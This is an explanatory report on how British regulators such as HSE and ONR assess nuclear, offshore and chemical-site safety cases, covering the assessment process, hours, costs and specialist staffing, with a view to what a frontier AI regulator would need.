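# How regulators that assess safety cases are staffed and paid for, and what a frontier AI regulator would need

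## What a safety case regulator does and why its expertise matters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a facility or system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, companies that run nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas installations and large chemical works write their own safety cases, and specialists at public regulators judge them. The two main regulators are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees safety at work across most of the economy, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which was part of HSE until 2014. Governments and researchers have considered a similar arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time. A developer would write the case, and a regulator would have to agree to it before the developer trained or deployed the model. The cost of such a regulator would depend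 heavily on the staff it needed, which in turn depends on the kind of judgement a safety case requires.

ONR's inspectors work from its guide *Safety cases*, which divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the company must show to be true, for example that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. The arguments are the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts, with the assumptions stated. The evidence includes engineering calculations, experimental results and operating records. A case for a large site runs to many documents, usually with one overall report at the top. ONR prescribes no format or notation and tells inspectors not to insist on one. Inspectors must decide whether the logic and the evidence demonstrate safety.

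The company that writes the safety case is the dutyholder, which means the law makes it responsible for safety. It may buy analysis from consultants, but ONR expects it to understand the assumptions and limits of that analysis and to run the plant in line with them. ONR also now expects a dutyholder to be open about where it has used artificial intelligence to draft a case or analyse safety. The dutyholder remains legally responsible even when it uses consultants or AI.

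### A platform as an example

Suppose a company operates a North Sea platform with gas compressors close to the crew's living quarters. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the company must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and taken suitable measures to control the risk. It must also show that its management system is adequate, including its control of contractors.

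In one part of its case, the company might claim that a gas leak at the compressors will not kill people in the quarters. It would argue that detectors will find the gas, valves will cut off the supply within seconds, and a blast wall will withstand the explosion of any gas that has already escaped. As evidence, it would offer explosion modelling, test records for the valves and design calculations for the wall.

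The regulator's specialists then examine the strand in detail. A process engineer asks whether the leak in the model is as large as a real one could be. An explosion specialist asks whether the model suits a space crowded with pipework, and a control engineer asks whether anyone tested the valves under realistic conditions. If the answers are poor, the regulator can require more information and changes to the case.

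The company must submit its safety case at least six months before it starts operating, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period, and it may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case. Material changes also need the regulator's acceptance, and the company must review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator can direct the company to revise an accepted case. If the revisions are not good enough, the regulator can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

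Under a permissioning regime, an activity may not start or continue until the regulator has agreed to it. HSE reserves permissioning for work with significant hazard, risk or public concern. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* lists the forms of agreement: a consent, a licence, a letter of conclusion, or acceptance of a safety case or safety report. In each case, the regulator can expose people to an accident by agreeing too easily, or keep a sound installation idle by wrongly refusing or taking a year too long.

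### Who regulates what

Parliament introduced nuclear site licensing in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England released radioactive material into the air. ONR now issues licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Each licence allows a company to operate a nuclear installation on a particular site and carries conditions, several of which concern the safety case. ONR explains that condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, while conditions 14 and 15 require it to have arrangements for producing cases and reviewing them periodically. ONR expects a review at least every ten years unless there is a robust justification for a longer interval. Under the licence, ONR judges individual safety cases as a project moves from design to construction, operation and decommissioning. It will also examine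 a new reactor design before anyone holds a licence to build it.

The offshore safety case regime came out of the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. His central recommendation, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should have to prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. HSE had only recently taken charge of offshore safety when Barrell (1992), writing from its new Offshore Safety Division, explained that the Offshore Safety Act of that year completed the transfer of responsibility and gave a legal basis for replacing the existing rules.

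HSE now shares the work with the government's offshore environmental regulator. By law, HSE and the Secretary of State jointly decide whether to accept an oil or gas installation's safety case, and the partnership is called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE decides alone for installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen.

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) cover chemical works and other onshore sites with large stocks of dangerous substances. Operators of sites with the largest stocks, the "upper tier", must produce a safety report, which serves as a safety case. HSE examines the report jointly with the environmental regulator for England, Wales or Scotland, and at nuclear establishments ONR takes HSE's place.

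The legal effect differs from the offshore one. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authorities only communicate the conclusions of their examination of a safety report or, if necessary, prohibit operation, although HSE sometimes speaks of a report's "acceptance". The operator of a new site may not start construction or operation until it has those conclusions. An existing site can keep operating while the authorities examine its revised report, unless they prohibit it. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* gives the test for prohibition as evidence that the measures for preventing accidents, or limiting their effects, are seriously deficient.

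| Industry | Who judges the case | Name of the document | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | ONR | Safety case | Licenses the operator of the site, then judges cases under the licence |
| Offshore oil and gas | HSE and the Secretary of State, jointly | Safety case | Accepts the case or does not; no operation without acceptance |
| Upper-tier chemical and storage sites | HSE (ONR at nuclear establishments) with the national environmental regulator | Safety report | Reaches conclusions; can prohibit operation |

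### Checking a rule and judging an argument

An inspector who enforces a fixed rule checks whether an object meets it. If the rule requires a vessel wall to be at least 12 millimetres thick, the inspector measures the wall. Whoever wrote the rule did the engineering beforehand, so the inspector can enforce it competently without being able to calculate the required thickness.

Offshore regulation before Piper Alpha leaned towards prescription. Mansfield (1992) contrasted its "older prescriptive style" with the goal-setting rules that were to supplement it, under which operators would regulate themselves and demonstrate the result in a safety case. Under goal-setting rules, the law sets the goal, such as controlling the risk of a major accident, and leaves the means to the company. In its *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), the offshore trade body OGUK says its members are responsible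 for setting out and justifying how they manage their risks. Much of the engineering thinking has therefore moved from rule-writers to operators, and the regulator has to check it.

HSE has written detailed criteria for its COMAH assessors, but HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment* shows that they help less when a company hasn't followed a published standard. If the company built its pressure vessels to a published standard, the assessor can look for the reference and for a justification of any departure from it. If the company used its own design code, it should show that the code is relevant and explain how it validated the code, and the assessor has to judge that validation. If it used no standard at all, perhaps because the design is new, it should show how it assures itself that the equipment is fit for purpose. The assessor must then rely on the company's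 reasoning, some account of its design reviews, and his or her own knowledge of how such equipment fails.

Assessors also have to use judgement in applying other criteria. HSE tells them that a refinery may have to show a full risk-based inspection programme, while a simple chemical warehouse probably does not. After checking the individual criteria, the assessor has to decide how much any failure to meet them matters to the justification as a whole. HSE's *Safety report assessment guide* claims only that such criteria help assessors reach "consistent professional judgements".

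Omissions are the hardest flaws to catch in a safety case. If a form of corrosion never occurred to the company, its report won't mention it. ONR devotes an appendix of its guide to the shortcomings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. For COMAH reports, HSE asks each technical assessor to judge whether the company's search for hazards took adequate account of the assessor's own discipline. Assessors can only do this by preparing their own list of hazards and comparing it with the company's. In effect, they sketch the argument they would have written for the plant and look for what the company's version lacks, so the work needs people who could have written the argument themselves.

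No one person could assess the safety case for a whole refinery or reactor, so a team has to do it, with specialists covering each discipline. ONR tells inspectors to remember the limits of their professional knowledge when a submission mixes nuclear safety with other subjects, and to consult colleagues or other regulators.

Checking the steps that appear in a safety case is easier than writing them, which is a reason to think that a regulator can manage with fewer specialists than the industry has. This helps much less when the regulator has to notice a hazard that the case leaves out. Offshore, independent verifiers also do some of the checking. They examine the equipment on which safety depends, and the operator must consider their reservations before it declares that its list of such equipment and the maintenance scheme are suitable. HSE still has to judge whether the company's account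 of its major accident risks, from which that list follows, is right. All of this is reasoning from the nature of the task, not a measured effect of expertise on accident rates.

### The operator knows more

The regulator also knows less about the plant than the company does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. The company's engineers designed the plant or commissioned the people who did. They run it every day, and they know which repairs were awkward and which alarms the crew has learned to ignore. They can also call on equipment makers and consultants. The regulator's specialist has other dutyholders to oversee and learns about the plant largely from documents the company wrote. Together, the companies in an industry employ more specialists than their regulator does.

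The law goes some way towards helping regulators get the information they need. Offshore, a dutyholder must supply the further information that the regulator needs before it can accept a case, and under COMAH an operator must give the authorities all the assistance necessary for their work. But the regulator's staff have to know what to ask for. A specialist who has seen explosion models go wrong in crowded spaces will ask how a modelling report's results change when the assumptions about the pipework change, while a generalist will have no particular reason to doubt the report.

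Sampling raises the same problem. HSE's *Understanding COMAH* tells operators that the authorities do not aim to look at everything on an inspection and concentrate on the most critical control measures, especially those most vulnerable to failure. Choosing those measures takes specialist knowledge. If inspectors choose badly, they leave the weak part of the plant unexamined, however carefully they look at the rest.

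A regulator can work with far less knowledge of the plant than the operator has, because the burden of proof lies with the company. An offshore assessor who remains unconvinced does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous, since it cannot operate unless the regulator accepts its safety case. But the regulator's staff must be able to find the claims on which the case depends, ask for the right evidence and recognise a bad answer. Otherwise the burden of proof protects nobody, because they cannot tell a sound case from one that is only well written.

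The operator often pays for the regulator's work. HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) charges each dutyholder for all the time that inspectors spend assessing its safety case. Unlike an ordinary client, the company cannot take its case to a cheaper or friendlier assessor. But paying for the assessor's time gives it a reason to contest every question that it thinks unnecessary, and an assessor who cannot explain why a question matters will find it hard to insist on an answer.

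An assessor who lacks expertise may also be too cautious. Someone who cannot tell which claims matter most to a safety case has little choice but to ask for more documentation on all of them. Excessive caution is a current complaint in the nuclear industry, although not one that has been attributed mainly to ignorance. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the Prime Minister, found that regulators frequently make over-conservative and costly decisions. It blamed risk aversion, the use of complex procedures as protection, and a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. It also reported that most of the organisations consulted stressed the credibility of British nuclear regulators and the trust placed in them. These findings suggest that expert assessors are necessary for proportionate decisions but do not guarantee them.

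Fingleton recommended that the safety case go back to being a document for the dutyholder's own use. ONR responded in June 2026 by replacing two older guides with its present one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) said the shorter guidance would let inspectors concentrate on proportionate regulation. Less detailed guidance also leaves more to the inspector's judgement.

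## How a safety case is assessed and how many hours it takes

ONR documents its procedure most fully in its generic design assessments (GDAs), in which it reviews a reactor design over several years, before anyone has chosen a site or operator. GDA is voluntary, though the government expects reactor designers to go through it. The UK HPR1000, a reactor that Chinese and French companies proposed for Bradwell in Essex, went through the whole process between 2017 and 2022. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) describes how more than 40 inspectors assessed the safety case and reached a decision.

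### One assessment from submission to decision

General Nuclear System, the company that submitted the design, spent most of 2017 setting up its teams and writing a preliminary safety report. ONR did no technical assessment during that time, but its inspectors began to learn the design and held discussions in Britain and China to explain what they would expect. They then examined the safety case's claims for a year from November 2017, its arguments for the next 15 months, and its evidence for 23 months from February 2020, in what ONR calls Step 4. The company submitted more than 3,400 documents during Step 4, including new versions of its main safety report as problems emerged during the assessment.

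Inspectors chose what to sample before Step 4 began. Each wrote an assessment plan for their discipline, naming the aspects to concentrate on, the standards to apply and the key documents the company had promised. The plan also covered possible shortfalls left from the previous stage and the points where the work depended on another discipline. ONR shared these plans with the company.

ONR divided the work among 21 disciplines, including chemistry, civil engineering, human factors and security, and sorted them into three groups, each with its own lead. Some topics belong to no single discipline, which is why heating and ventilation had caused trouble in earlier GDAs. ONR identified 22 such topics and gave each one a small team from the relevant disciplines, a technical lead to combine the findings and a sponsor to help resolve differences of professional opinion. Early in Step 4, the inspectors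 also gave the whole case a "health check" against a common set of questions, and the company drew up an improvement plan in response.

Inspectors then put their questions to the company in three grades:

- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information, and does not imply that anything is wrong. ONR raised 1,681 over the whole project, 1,098 of them in Step 4, or about 11 a week.
- A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve. ONR raised 56.
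- A regulatory issue is a shortfall serious enough to stop ONR accepting the design. ONR raised none.

The inspectors also attended 656 technical meetings with the company during Step 4, held remotely because of the pandemic.

Each discipline's findings went into an assessment report. A senior specialist in the subject, the "professional lead", checked that inspectors applied standards consistently. ONR's project report summarised the specialists' work and recommended acceptance. The Chief Nuclear Inspector was responsible for the decision, and ONR issued its Design Acceptance Confirmation in February 2022. The head of the project had also commissioned a separate internal review, which confirmed that the team had followed its own arrangements.

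By the end of the assessment, the company had made 95 design modifications, and ONR had listed 243 findings for a future operator to resolve during detailed design or on the site. Although ONR had accepted the design, an operator would still need a nuclear site licence, and then ONR's consent before starting any construction that affects nuclear safety. At that stage ONR would look at the site, the operator and any changes to the design, but would not reassess the whole design.

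### What sampling can miss

Split equally among 40 inspectors, 3,400 documents come to 85 each, or one every five working days for 23 months. Inspectors also had to fit meetings, queries and reports into those days, and many documents would have needed readers from more than one discipline. ONR therefore sampled the submissions. It says it chose the size and scope of the sample so that the assessment would be meaningful and could support robust conclusions.

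An inspector who samples a safety case traces a few claims through the arguments to the calculations and test results that support them. If those claims are well supported, the inspector has some reason to trust the way the company produced the rest. If the inspector finds a mistake, it makes sense to read more and check whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere.

Sampling documents works well for detecting a company that is careless throughout, but much less well for finding a careful company's one bad mistake. Suppose inspectors read one document in five, picked at random. If a serious error appears in only one document, they have an 80% chance of missing it. If the same kind of error appears in ten documents, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%.

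Inspectors choose the parts they think matter most for safety rather than sampling at random, so they are more likely to catch an error in those parts but less likely to catch one elsewhere. A hazard that both the company and the inspector consider minor may get no scrutiny. Sharing the assessment plans probably saves many queries, but it adds a further risk, because a company that knows which documents the inspectors will read can take more trouble over those.

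### Hours for an offshore safety case

HSE assesses an offshore safety case on a much smaller scale and to a shorter deadline, which is set by the usual minimum of six months between submission and start-up. Assessors work mainly from the document, sometimes visit the company's offices, and rarely go to the installation as part of the assessment. To help companies estimate their bills, HSE publishes the time it spent on five cases.

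| Installation | Inspector-days | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Novel cylindrical floating production and storage vessel, North Sea | 150 | 1,110 |
| Floating oil and gas production unit, 35 to 40 people aboard | 110 | 814 |
| Two linked fixed platforms, about 80 people aboard | 85 | 629 |
| Mobile deep-water drilling unit, about 90 people aboard | 38 | 281 |
| Normally unattended gas platform | 18 | 133 |

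HSE warns that these figures may not be typical. They also leave out some of the work around a case. HSE starts counting assessment time when the case arrives and stops when it has communicated its findings. It records as inspection any advice on a particular case before submission, any follow-up that does not delay the conclusion, and work on the company's five-yearly thorough review.

Inspection can take more of the regulator's time than the original assessment. HSE says a typical offshore inspection by three inspectors uses about 30 inspector-days, and that it inspects an installation up to twice a year. Two inspections a year would take 300 inspector-days over five years, twice as many as the longest assessment in the table. A regulator that recruited only enough people to read safety cases would be badly short of staff once the installations were running.

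### COMAH reports and nuclear permissions

Examining a COMAH safety report is also mostly desk-based, according to HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025). If the authorities decide from the report that they should visit the site, they record the visit as inspection. HSE and the environmental regulator each record and invoice their own time, so one regulator's hours would not show the full effort. The guidance says the time depends on the type of report, the hazards and the complexity of the information, but it gives no examples in hours.

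A slow examination costs the operator of an existing COMAH site much less than it costs an offshore company waiting to start up, because the site can keep running in the meantime.

The available charges for nuclear regulation cover whole sites rather than single permissions. In answer to a freedom of information request, ONR (2023) reported total charges of £126,506 to Tradebe Inutec and £361,858 to Magnox, two companies at Winfrith in Dorset. These sums cover all the services ONR provided to each company in the period requested, so dividing them by an hourly rate would not give the hours spent on one permission.

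A permission can cover a narrow question. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes a targeted assessment of the updated safety case for Hartlepool power station, where the graphite in the reactor cores loses weight with use. The assessment gave ONR enough confidence to lift a "hold point", a stage that a company may not pass without the regulator's agreement, so the station could run its cores for longer. An assessment this narrow would presumably take a small fraction of the hours of a GDA.

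### The cost of a full design assessment

ONR (2022) has released what each of the four completed GDAs cost it, including contractors, and ONR gives the years they took.

| Reactor design | Duration | Cost to ONR |
|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 to 2012 | £31.0 million |
| AP1000 | 2007 to 2017, with a pause of several years | £34.5 million |
| UK ABWR | 2013 to 2017 | £34.0 million |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 to 2022 | £41.9 million |

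These figures exclude the environmental regulators' costs and the designers' own spending. ONR doesn't say whether it adjusted the figures for inflation, so the higher cost of the last assessment may not mean it took more work.

ONR's release gives neither hours nor an hourly rate, but ONR's hours on the UK HPR1000 can be roughly estimated from the cost of the assessment. ONR placed contracts worth about £9.3 million with outside experts, which leaves £32.6 million for its own work. Assuming a rate of £200 an hour, that is 163,000 hours, or about 217,000 if the rate is £150.

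The staffing figures allow a rough check on the 163,000 hours. Forty inspectors working full time for 23 months, at 220 days a year and 7.4 hours a day, would spend about 125,000 hours on Step 4 alone. Some of them probably split their time with other projects, which would lower that figure, while managers and the earlier steps would add to the total. The true number could therefore well be quite different from 163,000, but even 111,000 hours would be 100 times HSE's longest offshore example.

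ONR revised the GDA process in 2019, after the UK HPR1000 assessment had started, to make it more flexible for small and advanced reactors. Step 2 for Holtec's SMR-300, a small modular reactor, still took about 19 months, although this partial assessment looked only at the fundamental adequacy of the design and its documentation. It began in August 2024, according to Modern Power Systems' *Regulators complete assessment of Holtec SMR reactor*, and ONR published its concluding statement on 31 March 2026. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* announces further changes meant to remove duplication and reduce the time and effort needed for approval.

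### What makes an assessment long

HSE's offshore examples suggest that novelty adds a lot of assessment time. The cylindrical vessel took 1,110 hours to assess and the pair of fixed platforms took 629, although the platforms had more people aboard and produced more oil. With a new kind of vessel, assessors have fewer earlier cases and established standards to draw on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the vessel also stored oil and transferred it to tankers, and HSE doesn't report how good either submission was.

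HSE says its effort depends on the quality of the safety case. It encourages companies to discuss the key safety issues before they submit it, because the timetable leaves little room to sort out difficulties later.

In the early GDAs, the UK EPR and the AP1000 both reached the end of the main assessment with issues still open and needed a closure phase to resolve them. That phase added £7.5 million to the £23.5 million ONR had already spent on the UK EPR. For the AP1000, it added £11.5 million to £23 million, an increase of 50%. The two later designs needed no closure phase.

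Each extra discipline adds its own plan, questions and report, and its findings have to agree with those of the other disciplines. Twenty-one disciplines make 210 possible pairs. Most of these will have little to co-ordinate, but the UK HPR1000 assessment still had 22 cross-cutting topics that needed co-ordination.

The hours also rise as inspectors examine a safety case in more detail. ONR raised 583 queries on the UK HPR1000 in the 27 months it spent on claims and arguments, or about 22 a month. The rate rose to about 48 a month once its inspectors reached the evidence. For each query, ONR had to write the question, read the answer and decide whether it was good enough. Design changes added work because ONR had to consider how each one affected the disciplines that had already looked at the old version. Neither regulator breaks its hours down by cause, so outsiders can't tell which of these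 factors adds the most hours.

### Safety cases that have grown too long

Some of the hours go on material that may not need to be in the case. Fingleton's review of nuclear regulation found that safety cases had become longer and more technical, which used up huge resources at the companies and made the cases harder for the regulator to review. He warned that people could no longer pick out the main points from the detail.

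Fingleton blamed companies, regulators and consultants. Companies add analysis and safety features because they expect that to be easier than arguing with the regulator. Inspectors, or the experts they subcontract assessments to, may concentrate on minor detail, and regulators sometimes fail to tell a company that it has done more than it needs to. Consultants who work on safety cases have little incentive to make them simpler. An earlier UK government review had also noted that ONR's inspectors were autonomous and that both the organisation and individuals within it were cautious.

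One of his examples comes from the GDA of the UK ABWR. Its designer, Hitachi-GE, put the spent fuel pool on the reactor's operating deck, as is standard for that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, a station with a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the argument had taken significant time and money.

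This is a serious charge, but it is hard to judge how common such episodes are. Fingleton gives no references for his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, and he gives no hours for this one. ONR's total for the UK ABWR is slightly below its total for the AP1000, so the dispute doesn't show there either. If the argument was as wasteful as he suggests, most of the waste was probably on the designer's side.

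Other examples in the review suggest that the problem lay with the companies. One company told Fingleton that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

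In its annual report, ONR did not dispute the diagnosis and said it had begun to implement the recommendations. It also said that a forum of senior operators had produced firm commitments to simplify the structure of safety cases. ONR has revised its main assessment principles, but is waiting for a government panel on tolerable risk before consulting on them. It reported that it had missed its own target for showing that inspectors direct their effort according to risk, and accepted that Fingleton's taskforce had shown there was more to do. ONR's measures are recent, and it has not yet reported that safety cases are getting shorter or quicker to assess.

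An older account by ONR gives some support to the regulator's side, using figures from NNB GenCo, the company building the UK EPR at Hinkley Point C. Only 7% of the modifications in one phase of detailed design had a significant impact, and that category included changes that mattered only for cost or schedule. Nuclear safety therefore accounted for only part of the 7%, but ONR doesn't say how much. The figures don't cover how much paperwork or assessment time the modifications took.

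### Whether AI saves assessors' time

ONR ran a funded programme of AI pilots from September 2025 to March 2026 and has given all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, ONR describes the pilot closest to assessment work, which experiments with language models that help inspectors find key information in safety case documents more quickly. Inspectors still carry out the assessment and make the decisions. ONR does not appear to have published how many hours this saves.

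The clearest number so far comes from ONR, where an AI-informed process shortened the technical guides for inspectors by an average of 36%. Shorter guides may save some reading, but inspectors spend most of an assessment on the company's documents.

ONR's better-known AI project, described in *Regulatory sandboxing*, was instead a trial of how companies could safely use AI systems inside nuclear installations. ONR (2026) drew lessons from it about the skills needed to develop and assess such systems, how to provide assurance about them, and how they fit into existing safety cases. ONR is now paying for more training for inspectors, so for now this kind of AI adds to what assessors have to learn and assess.

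AI may at first save companies more time than it saves regulators. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that, in a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, an AI tool drafted a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department said a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter considered it consistent with a normal first version. If drafting becomes that fast while checking still takes an inspector's time, companies will have less reason to keep their safety cases short, and regulators could have more to read.

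## How many specialists HSE and ONR employ, and in which disciplines

ONR employed an average of 658 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff in 2025/26, down from 668 the year before, and reduced its workforce earlier than it had forecast. In July 2026 the government told MPs that ONR could deliver its strategy in 2026/27 and 2027/28 broadly within its existing workforce, according to UK Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2026).

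Many of these people do not judge safety cases. In 2024 the government told Parliament, in an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, that 408 of ONR's 671 staff (61%) were nuclear inspectors with previous experience in the nuclear industry. It is unclear from the answer whether ONR also had inspectors without that experience, but ONR does recruit some people from other high-hazard industries.

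An older breakdown is clearer. According to ONR's *Inspector roles and pay* (2021), a response to a freedom of information request, it had 654 staff in June 2021:

- 382 regulatory specialists in the three main pay bands
- 7 regulatory specialists at senior civil service level
- 22 junior specialists, who were nuclear associates or worked on safeguards, the checks that account for civil nuclear material
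- 243 administrative and corporate staff

ONR therefore had about three support staff for every five specialists. A new regulator with the same ratio would need about 35 support staff for 60 specialists.

### Disciplines at ONR

ONR sorts its specialists into four job families, each with several disciplines: nuclear safety, nuclear security, safeguards, and conventional health and safety combined with fire safety. Nuclear safety includes fault analysis (working out what follows when equipment fails or people make mistakes), civil and mechanical engineering, control and instrumentation, and human factors. Cyber security is part of nuclear security.

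The 2021 request asked ONR how many inspectors it had in human factors, cyber and other disciplines. ONR replied with totals for each job family and pay band, because its pay structure doesn't distinguish the disciplines within a family. Those totals therefore don't show how many people cover fault analysis or human factors.

ONR's 382 main-band specialists would average roughly 18 per discipline if they were spread evenly over the 21 disciplines it used for the UK HPR1000. The real distribution is surely uneven, and many of these specialists spend much of their time on operating sites. The UK HPR1000 assessment used about two inspectors per discipline, so a discipline with 18 people could staff several such assessments, but one with four could staff only two and would have nobody left for other work. In 2025/26, ONR worked on the designs of three small modular reactors as well as regulating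 its existing sites.

### HSE's inspectors since 2010

HSE is much larger than ONR, but it covers workplaces from farms to oil platforms. The *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* gives an average of 2,954 FTE staff for the year. At the end of March 2025 HSE had 2,986, of whom 975 were inspectors or visiting staff, including officers with a narrower role than an inspector's.

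The same accounts list 1,688 "other professional or specialist staff", up from 1,396 two years earlier. This group excludes specialist inspectors, so its growth doesn't mean HSE has more people to assess safety cases. Baker reported in *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter* that the group grew by nearly 50% between 2017/18 and 2023/24, while the number of inspectors stayed broadly the same. Some of the growth came from new duties, such as regulating chemicals after Britain left the European Union.

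HSE had 899 full-time-equivalent inspectors at the end of October 2025, according to an answer by the minister Stephen Timms republished in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive* (2025). This is the most recent count of inspectors alone, and it includes managers, trainees and specialists but doesn't list specialists separately. Of the 899, 126 were in Band 4, the grade in which HSE employs trainee inspectors.

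How far the number of HSE inspectors has fallen since 2010 depends on which count is used. Prospect, a union that represents HSE staff, counts inspectors of every grade and division in *HSE under pressure* (2023). Construction Enquirer's *HSE inspector numbers fall by 25%* (2017) reports figures for "frontline" inspectors obtained by the union Unite. The government's series for frontline inspectors, republished by Parallel Parliament, includes ONR's inspectors until 2012/13, so only the later years are comparable.

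| Source of the count | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect, all inspectors | 1,187 in 2010 | 974 in 2022 | −18% |
| Unite, frontline inspectors | 1,311 in 2010 | 980 at the end of 2016 | −25% |
| Government, frontline inspectors without ONR | 1,051 in 2013/14 | 978 in 2017/18 | −7% |

The later figures almost agree, so most of the disagreement is about HSE's 2010 figure. Both unions have an interest in showing a large fall, but the government's series also declines, and the drop has continued since. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, HSE had an average of 967 FTE inspectors in 2020/21. The October 2025 figure is 7% lower.

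The number of specialist inspectors is harder to track. HSE had 204 in October 1988, and Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, lists their disciplines as explosives, construction engineering, mechanical engineering, chemical (including biotechnology) and electrical. HSE planned to increase the number in its technology division from 192 to about 230 within months. Prospect reports that the number of specialist inspectors has fallen less sharply than the number of general inspectors, but it gives no totals.

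### Offshore and chemical specialists

By contrast, HSE's offshore staff grew from 112 in 2010 to 131 in 2014 and 148 in 2015/16, according to Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2015). The minister said that all of HSE's offshore inspectors and support staff spent part of their time on safety cases, and that its laboratory scientists also contributed. The figures therefore show how many offshore staff HSE could draw on for assessment, not how much time they spent on it.

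More recently, Energy Voice reported around 120 HSE inspectors for offshore oil and gas. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 148, which included support staff. Prospect says inspector numbers have fallen in the Energy Division, but HSE's *Energy Division* lists gas supply, pipelines and mines alongside offshore work, so the division's total could fall without any loss of offshore inspectors.

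The available evidence on staffing for chemical sites under COMAH is about shortages. HSE spent £1.2 million more on COMAH work in 2024/25 than it recovered in fees, and attributed this mainly to staff turnover. It had fewer staff than planned, and trainees had replaced some experienced staff. Prospect says its members have reported large numbers of COMAH sites without the agreed inspection plan they should have, because HSE is short of both general and specialist inspectors. These reports come from a union and include no count of the sites, but HSE's own explanation of its deficit makes them more believable.

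The COMAH workforce can be estimated from its cost. HSE's total operating expenditure is about £101,000 per FTE employee. At that rate, the £10.1 million it spent on COMAH work would pay for about 100 people, and the £17.7 million it spent on offshore safety would pay for about 174. Both estimates are probably too high, because specialists cost more than the average employee, but the offshore estimate is in the same range as the published headcounts.

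### Staff per site

Dividing these numbers by the number of sites gives very different results for the three industries. The nuclear and COMAH site counts below are round figures assumed for the calculation. The offshore count is from the training company Astutis, whose *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025) reports that HSE found failures to comply with the law across 102 installations in 2024. HSE regulates at least that many, so the offshore ratio is an upper limit.

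| Industry | Staff counted | Sites | Staff per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 658, in all roles | about 35 | 19 |
| Offshore oil and gas | about 120 inspectors | at least 102 | 1.2 at most |
| COMAH | about 100, estimated from costs | about 900 | 0.1 |

The nuclear ratio includes ONR's support staff, and it falls to about 12 if we count only the 408 inspectors from the 2024 answer. Some of those inspectors work on security, safeguards or the transport of radioactive material, and others assess reactor designs that don't yet have a site.

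Sites also differ within each industry. Sellafield has old ponds and silos full of waste, plutonium stores and hundreds of other buildings, and takes far more of ONR's time than a small site with one facility. Offshore, HSE took about six times as long to assess the safety case for one floating production unit as it did for an unattended gas platform. The COMAH total includes many lower-tier sites, which don't have to submit a safety report. It also leaves out the environmental regulators' staff who share the work.

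The ratios are therefore weak evidence of whether any of these industries has enough inspectors. A new regulator would do better to estimate how many hours specialists in each discipline will need to assess the submissions it receives.

Comparisons with other countries have a similar problem. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), also decides whether to accept operators' safety cases. But NOPSEMA covers environmental management as well as safety and well integrity, so its headcount includes environmental specialists. In Britain, the equivalent specialists work for HSE's partner in the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. A fair comparison with HSE's offshore staff would include only NOPSEMA's safety and well integrity staff.

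### When only two people cover a subject

By total headcount, HSE seems to have plenty of offshore inspectors. If 120 inspectors each work 220 days a year, they have 26,400 days in total, enough to assess 176 safety cases as demanding as the longest of HSE's published examples. They also have to inspect installations, investigate accidents and train recruits, but a third of those days would still cover 58 such cases.

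This calculation treats inspectors as interchangeable, but a structural engineer with a free month can't use it to judge an explosion model. If a case needs eight disciplines and the regulator is short of specialists in one, it can't reach a decision even when the other seven have finished their work.

Suppose a regulator has 40 specialists, two in each of 20 disciplines. It receives 20 safety cases a year, and each needs 15 days of an explosion specialist's time, or 300 days in all. The two explosion specialists can each spend 180 days a year on assessment, so they can keep up, with 360 days between them.

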